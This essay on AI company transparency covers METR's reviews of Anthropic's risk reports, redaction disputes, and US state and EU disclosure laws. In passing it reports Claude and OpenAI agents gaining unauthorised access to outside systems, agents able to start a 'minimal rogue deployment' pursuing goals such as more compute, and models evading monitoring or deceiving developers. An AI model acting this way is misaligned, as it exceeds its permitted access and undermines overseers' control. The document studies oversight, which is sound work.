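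The general public has less expertise and less access than any of these groups. But when a company publishes a figure, nobody has to choose the right readers in advance, and someone who would never have been on a list of trusted recipients may spot a problem with it. The company also can't quietly withdraw the figure later.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) advises companies to work out who will read a report and what decision it should help with before they write it. One document is unlikely to satisfy all readers, because they need different information. Investors need to know about financial risks to decide where to put their money. Governments need to know how a company affects society and the economy, while civil society groups need to know how it affects people's rights. AI researchers need information that would help them make the technology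 safer.

Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from accounting, under which information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. A benchmark score may be material to a researcher but not to an investor. Companies like to describe their programmes, but Allison-Hope and Wallace think readers are more likely to need broader facts, such as where the main risks lie and who in management and on the board is responsible for them. They also want companies to report on a fixed schedule and in a standard format, which occasional essays by a chief executive do not provide.

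The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, applied this approach in draft recommendations earlier in 2026. The recommendations are meant to help companies identify the material facts about AI for their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The draft was still open for comment in late September. Wallace works for the Partnership and Allison-Hope has it as a client, so they are partly promoting their own work.

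Much of their work focuses on investors, which is a weakness when the concern is concentrated power. They argue that investors have reason to care about society too, because public anger can damage a business, as the backlash against data centres shows. This argument holds for problems people can see. But if three executives had sole use of a company's best model, the public might never hear of it, and the arrangement could even raise the share price.

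### The case for secrecy

Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer 15 questions about their internal models, but they also consider why developers might refuse. Some answers would expose trade secrets. A competitor that learns how a developer divides its compute, or which family an internal model belongs to, may be able to detect a new training run long before the release. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents could weaken security by helping an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. And if one company revealed that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research.

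The concern that disclosure will encourage companies to race is the hardest to settle, because governments need the same figures to judge whether to intervene. Disclosing how much a company's research has sped up, but not how, gives competitors a motive to hurry without giving them a method to copy. That motive may be dangerous enough, but secrecy doesn't reliably remove it, because executives who can't see a competitor's figures may assume the worst.

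Companies also have a less respectable reason to withhold information, which is to protect their reputations. A developer that admits its agents work for days with little human review will attract bad press and perhaps a regulator's attention. Charnock and colleagues concede that no way of sharing the information fully removes this risk. For the public, the risk is a reason in favour of disclosure. But outsiders can't tell whether a company blacked out a paragraph to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

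### A summary for the public, details for a few

The usual answer is to publish a summary and give the details to people the company trusts. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish their computing use as proportions instead of hours and give regulators or auditors the exact figures in confidence. A developer could also tell auditors about a model at once and the public after a short delay. Delay makes most sense when the danger of disclosure fades over time, since a description of a hole in a monitoring system is much less useful to an attacker once the company has fixed the hole.

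Anthropic makes much the same argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators will therefore see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the public must trust the evaluators to understand what they see, report it honestly and keep it safe. The evaluator that Anthropic uses most is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a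 codename.

Every extra recipient of information gives attackers another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. But with very few recipients, one reviewer's mistake may go unnoticed because nobody else can look at the same evidence.

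### Why a company's own report needs checking

Even a company that wants to report honestly can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident, rather than METR's reviewers, but they found it because they had to prepare material for outside reviewers.

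Some errors in a company's reporting favor the company. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, in which it makes its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", and objected to the survey's small sample and framing. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own later tests and the lack of any reports of the model automating a key field supported it.

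A statement can also be accurate and still leave out what readers most need. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, while a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3.

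Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment. This may be a useful experiment, but few people would accept it as a substitute for outside review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends a policy of "trust but verify". It calls for companies to publish more, and also for outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for evaluators, so that the public doesn't depend entirely on what companies choose to publish.

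### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the March review, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

The October 2026 review covered the part of the August report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models'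 limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also convinced Jurkovic and colleagues that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

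Reassurance based on models' limited abilities lasts only until the models improve, so the speed of improvement matters. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

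Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

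METR's access mattered because several of the models in the analysis were unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could explain the rise as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to believe.

METR could also put the company's more striking numbers in context. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that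 this was uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers didn't agree on a figure.

The public can check little of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it and, as Brinsa reports, said readers had to rely on METR's own judgement "much more than would be ideal".

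The explanation is credible for methods that a competitor could copy. The redactions do less to prevent racing in general, since METR was free to publish the headline estimate, and news like "twice as fast" makes competitors hurry. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full evidence without anyone publishing it.

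METR used the same access to check the August report in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have found it very hard to make that case.

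The gap that matters most for concentrated power came from an unfinished check, not from redactions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason. But Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how it allocates compute, and outsiders still have to trust the company that the measure is accurate.

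### Four companies at once

METR has also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. The four let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine private evidence about how the companies control their agents.

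The researchers considered what harmful things the agents could do, why they might try and whether anything would stop them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, their main conclusion was that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "minimal rogue deployment", a small operation in which agents pursue their own goals, such as getting more compute.

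According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR's own summary reposted by backlist, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the public report notes otherwise. That is a much better result than in November, although the companies were also protecting less sensitive material than the details of how Anthropic speeds up its research.

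A joint assessment has some advantages over four separate ones. METR can look for the same problems at every company, and no company has to admit to them alone, which may make it easier to take part. The shared conclusion also suggests that the problem is industry-wide and not limited to one careless developer. But a joint assessment is less useful to a customer who wants to know which of the four companies is safest.

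### What makes a reviewer independent

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. Financial independence is the easiest of these to check. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR accepts similar help from other developers. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for its own use of public models. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, and this gives developers more influence over it than the free use does.

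Personal ties are harder to avoid. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Accountants with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Frontier companies want to hire the few people able to evaluate frontier models, and disclosure is a weak remedy for the resulting conflicts of interest.

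Still, METR's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that it protects Anthropic. It has twice publicly called the company's evidence inadequate, and it drew attention to the redactions when it could have stayed quiet. Gyges's other objections are stronger, namely that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

A company can also shape a review by deciding what the reviewer examines. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests in November, and the cancelled compute check shows that it could do so in practice. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, among them METR and Apollo Research, which will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR's first assessment will cover only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning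 run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but METR can set its own priorities within that run.

Control over publication differs a good deal from one agreement to the next.

| Review | What the company can remove | What the reviewer can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | Anything, including the whole review | METR stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
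| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depend on what Anthropic removed |
| METR's new access at Anthropic | Only narrow categories set in advance | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

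The new terms at Anthropic are the best of these. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic has given up its veto, but the journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports that it can still redact customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, among other things. If Anthropic reads those categories broadly, it might still withhold much of what it withheld in November, because it describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

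An unusual restriction in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also means that if an engineer reveals a failed safeguard, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or some other proof before it can publish the information. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still tell readers that it refused.

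Reviewers also need to be able to return to check whether problems have been fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Apollo's team will stay for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

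METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them.

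## What the law requires companies to disclose

METR can examine AI companies only with their permission. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring some disclosure, but most of it concerns catastrophic accidents and misuse rather than who holds power.

| Law | In force | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
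| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same | 72 hours | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
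| California's AB 2013 | January 2026 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | None | None of its own |

### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set the pattern for the other two states. It covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Only large developers face the Act's civil penalties, so a smaller company that trained an equally powerful model would have to publish a short report about it, but the state couldn't fine it under the Act for failing to.

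The threshold targets the companies people worry about most. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used more than nine times the threshold, while Writer, which came second on the Transparency Index, used roughly a fortieth of it for the model it described. But many developers keep their compute figures secret, and none of the three states makes them publish any, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law applies to a given model. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify them. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered with them.

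### What companies publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it approaches ten subjects. They include how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

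The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They can include all of this in the system cards that many already publish.

A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its promises binding. But the company writes the framework, so it has an incentive to keep those promises modest. New York's version is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final form of the RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects.

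All three states let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. These explanations are better than unexplained redactions, but the company still makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret.

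### What only officials see

Outsiders know least about how companies use their own models internally, and the laws require companies to report on this to officials instead of the public. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose a different reasonable schedule if it tells the office. In New York, the state office that receives the summaries must agree to the change.

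Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what companies should disclose about their internal models. A developer could presumably report that it had assessed the risk and found it low, without mentioning how many people can use its best model or how much compute its AI agents consume.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows these reports further. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model must also contribute to it in one of three ways:

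- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Forethought's scenario, in which an executive builds a secret loyalty into the next model, fits this definition badly because the model would be under very close human control, but by the wrong person. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. These exclusions matter because a government could use a company's AI to take more power.

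### Incidents and whistleblowers

In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but allow only 72 hours for other incidents.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether these rules would cover the episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

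The deadlines also start at different points. OpenAI's engineers saw suspicious traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until July. California's 15 days run from discovery, which a company in that position would probably date to July. New York's 72 hours can start once a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the same company would have to justify how it interpreted the evidence it had in May.

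Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. The public will get annual summaries that combine the incidents and leave out company names. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Officials can share individual reports with other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. That would help a small state without its own AI office, but it wouldn't give the public any information.

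SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform directors of reports every quarter, except any director accused in the report.

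SB 53 would give much less protection to an accountant who noticed that one executive was using a tenth of the company's compute. The accountant's job isn't to manage safety incidents, and the executive may not have broken any of the Act's rules. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report violations of the law, but it is little help when the conduct is legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for telling a journalist. Illinois copied most of SB 53's whistleblower protections, and New York's Act has no whistleblower section.

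### Owners and auditors

New York and Illinois require large developers to list their owners, a disclosure that even the Transparency Index leaves out. A privately held developer must name everyone who has a stake of 5% or more, or had one in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%.

Anthropic's listing in November moved it from the first rule to the second. It would have had to name Amazon and Google under the first rule, but it may have nobody to name under the second. The founders' special share carries a majority of the general vote, but the acts don't specify whether a vote counts as an "interest" in the company. This matters little for a listed company, since its securities filings already show the large holders. The 5% rule could reveal more about OpenAI, but the acts require the states to publish the names of registered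 developers and don't clearly require them to publish the owners.

Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing this statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, which a large developer could easily afford for years.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. The California and New York legislatures both dropped audit requirements from their bills. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also began with an audit requirement.

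The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act and any other material the auditor reasonably needs, though the developer can ban copying and note-taking or require the work to be done on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

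These auditors will have a legal right to evidence that METR has had to negotiate for, but their task is narrower. They check whether the company has complied with the Act, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. They must also assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. No other requirement in the three states comes closer to examining who inside a company can say no. A company whose framework commits it to very little could still get a clean report by meeting those commitments.

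### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. They can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

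Developers also have to record the compute they used for training and give the figure to the European Commission's AI Office if it asks. The public can't get this figure, which Ritchie and her colleagues at Our World in Data want companies to publish.

The Code is a little more specific than SB 53 about internal use. As Charnock and colleagues note, a developer's report on a model must describe how the developer uses it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They find that this requirement also leaves open what the developer has to reveal; one sentence about coding assistance might be enough.

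### What the state laws leave out

Several of the proposed power indicators have no counterpart in any of the three state acts.

| Matter | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidential summary | Confidential summary | Confidential summary |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report | Confidential report | Confidential report |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None | For safety staff |
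| Owners | None | Filed with the state | Filed with the state |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Division of compute among teams | None | None | None |
| Compute provider | None | None | None |
| Largest customers and government contracts | None | None | None |
| Number of people with access to the best model | None | None | None |

The state laws overlap with only two of the Transparency Index's nine power indicators. The frameworks must cover internal governance and how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, which overlaps with the oversight indicator. The rules in California and Illinois on anonymous reporting overlap with the whistleblower indicator. The EU's documentation rules cover the compute that went into a model but not how the company divides its compute among teams.

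These gaps are understandable, because legislators wrote the acts to prevent catastrophes. Governor JB Pritzker had power in mind when he signed the Illinois law, and Capitol News Illinois quotes him warning against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability. But the law's disclosure requirements mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

New York could fill some of the gaps without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could plausibly ask how many people can use a developer's best internal model, since that affects the risk of misuse. A reporting rule about large customers would be harder to justify as a safety measure, and a company would probably challenge it.

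### Training data, the first test of compliance

California's AB 2013 has produced the clearest evidence of how companies respond to a legal duty to disclose. It applies to generative AI released or substantially modified since 2022, including models far below the frontier threshold. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve subjects, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work.

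*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds that the early summaries are broad and vague at best. OpenAI's summary closely resembles the list of broad sources that earned it no point on the Transparency Index, and a novelist still can't tell from it whether the company trained on her books. Copyright lawsuits encourage companies to be this vague.

xAI went further and challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The appeal matters beyond training data, since a ruling that compulsory summaries violate free speech could give companies an argument against other disclosure laws.

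Orr argues that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because outsiders still wouldn't know why the company chose that data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, programs that collect pages for training, but the public doesn't know how these crawlers prioritise pages. Research on other crawlers has found that prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Dataset documentation tends to describe a tidy series of steps, even though the builders made many ad hoc decisions that somebody could have contested.

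That is a fair criticism, but reasons are hard to standardise and easy to invent afterwards. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from what each reader needs. They separate descriptions of a dataset from access to it, and divide access into three levels. At the lowest, people can submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. At the next, they can see samples or parts of the data, and at the highest they can see all of it.

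AB 2013 requires companies only to describe their training data. Our novelist needs the lowest level of access to the data itself, which would answer her question without exposing the rest of the dataset. This should work well for a novel, which is long and distinctive, but less well for short passages, which may appear in many places.

Shen and colleagues also explain why officials would struggle to catch a false summary. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so testers who fail to extract a book have not shown that the company didn't use it. Questioning a model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid its data workers. Officials may have to wait for a worker or supplier to complain. The paper's inventory of disclosures lists no law that requires companies to name their data vendors or disclose the contracts behind licensed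 data. Those contracts would be the most useful data disclosure for anyone studying power, because they could show which publishers depend on which developers.

### Enforcement and federal law

In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's attorney general also has that job, except for fines for failing to register. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the New York oversight office's first full-time employee in September. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). By then the oversight office had opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January.

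State fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's compute and other commitments for the year after its listing come to about $8 million an hour, so California's maximum penalty for one violation equals less than eight minutes of those commitments. A public lawsuit for misleading the state would probably hurt a company more than the fine. EU fines can be much larger, since 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026.

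Congress could also override the state laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the federal administration's push for a single national law to replace them. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. Three large states use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common model is emerging even without a federal law.

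Each state has prepared for a federal law alongside its own by allowing developers to follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. New York would still require copies of the reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* would accept the federal rule only if that rule also required independent audits. A federal law that simply cancelled the state acts would remove these protections too.

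### What investors learn

Securities law has already made companies disclose facts about power that none of the AI laws covers. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement describes the company's business, finances, main risks, large shareholders and most important contracts. After the listing, the company must report every quarter and announce certain major events within days.

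Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026 and amended it in November. The public learned from these documents and the final prospectus who controls the company and how much it has committed to spend on compute. Anthropic had earned no points on compute in the 2025 Transparency Index, but it couldn't list without disclosing the spending figures. Investors needed them because a company that can't pay for its chips could collapse.

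Investors who bought shares can also sue for their losses if the registration statement contains a serious falsehood or omission. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their AI acts, so a shareholder misled about Anthropic's debts has a stronger claim than a resident misled about its safety tests, at least under these laws.

A company has to tell investors only what is material to their decisions, which usually depends heavily on size. Under American accounting rules, a listed company must disclose that a customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though it needn't name the customer. A company with revenue of $50 billion could therefore leave out any customer that paid it less than $5 billion. A $200 million contract to help a government monitor its citizens would be 0.4% of that revenue, so investors might reasonably ignore it, even though those citizens would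 want to know about it.

The same problem affects internal decisions. If a developer moved a tenth of its compute from safety work to training, its total spending might not change, and shareholders might welcome the move. The accounts would show what the company spent on research but not which team got the compute.

Coverage is also uneven, partly because OpenAI is still private. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has filed public accounts for years, but it doesn't report its AI laboratory as a separate business, so readers can't tell from the accounts how much Google spends on training its models.

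## Does disclosure lead to accountability?

Suppose legislators closed every one of these gaps, so that Alphabet reported its AI laboratory separately and OpenAI named its largest customers. The public would know much more, but it could hold the companies to account only if four things were true:

1. The information says something of substance.
2. Someone outside the company can understand it.
3. That person or body can impose a cost on the company or compel an answer.
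4. The company then changes its conduct, and not only its reporting.

Each premise is plausible, but the argument depends on all four. If each independently held in 70% of cases, all four would hold in only about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). In practice, the premises affect one another. For example, a regulator that can compel answers will usually get more substantive ones.

Shen and colleagues compared what readers need to know about training data with what the law gives them. They describe three fallacies in disclosure policy, in each of which legislators overlook a different gap between a rule and its purpose. A specification gap means that the required information couldn't achieve the purpose even if every company complied. An enforcement gap means that nobody makes sure that companies publish the information or that it is true. An impact gap means that even accurate information changes neither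 what the public understands nor what companies do.

### Saying something of substance

British annual reports are a good test of the first premise, because the law requires companies to describe their main risks in them. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to search 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies for passages about AI. The model then assigned each passage about AI risk to one of three levels.

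The sentence "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" gets the lowest rating, because any company could print it. A warning that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance duties gets the middle rating. The highest rating requires a company to describe a specific problem and what it is doing about it, such as spending £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a set date.

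| Year | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports rated substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Only about one in ten of the reports that mention AI risk discusses it in any depth (last row), and that proportion has stayed near a tenth since 2023. Critics of disclosure will cite this figure, while a defender could reply that substantive reports have multiplied about as fast as the rest. Both are right, but the critics have the stronger case because companies haven't become more specific with practice.

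The 4.3% is a slightly harsh measure. Each report gets the most common rating among its passages, so a company that explained one risk in detail and mentioned three others vaguely would miss the top level. Nearly four-fifths of the reports that mentioned AI risk did name a particular area of concern, but they didn't explain how the harm might occur or what the company was doing to prevent it.

Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations and can't tell which is right. Cautious language may be the norm in annual reports. Many boards may not yet have the expertise to write anything better, in which case the reports should improve. Companies may be vague on purpose, because a specific statement about a risk can frighten investors or help someone sue. If that is the main reason, they will stay vague until a regulator forces them to be specific.

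*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of American companies that mention AI at all in their annual filings rose from 13% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. Jaworski and Sutton note that the same research found little detail about how the companies reduce AI risks.

Companies almost never used these reports to admit that AI had already caused harm. The model flagged seven of the 9,821 reports as doing so, but when Jaworski and Sutton read the passages, they found that only four reports described a real incident. They think companies report incidents elsewhere, if at all.

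A disclosure rule can also require the wrong information. Suppose legislators want to be sure that a medical model's training data represent the patients it will serve. A company could fully comply with a rule that requires a description of the data without showing that they are representative, because an auditor would need a large random sample to check. Shen and colleagues add that even the sample might not be enough, since developers can correct for unbalanced data during training. A better rule might cover how the finished model performs for different patients.

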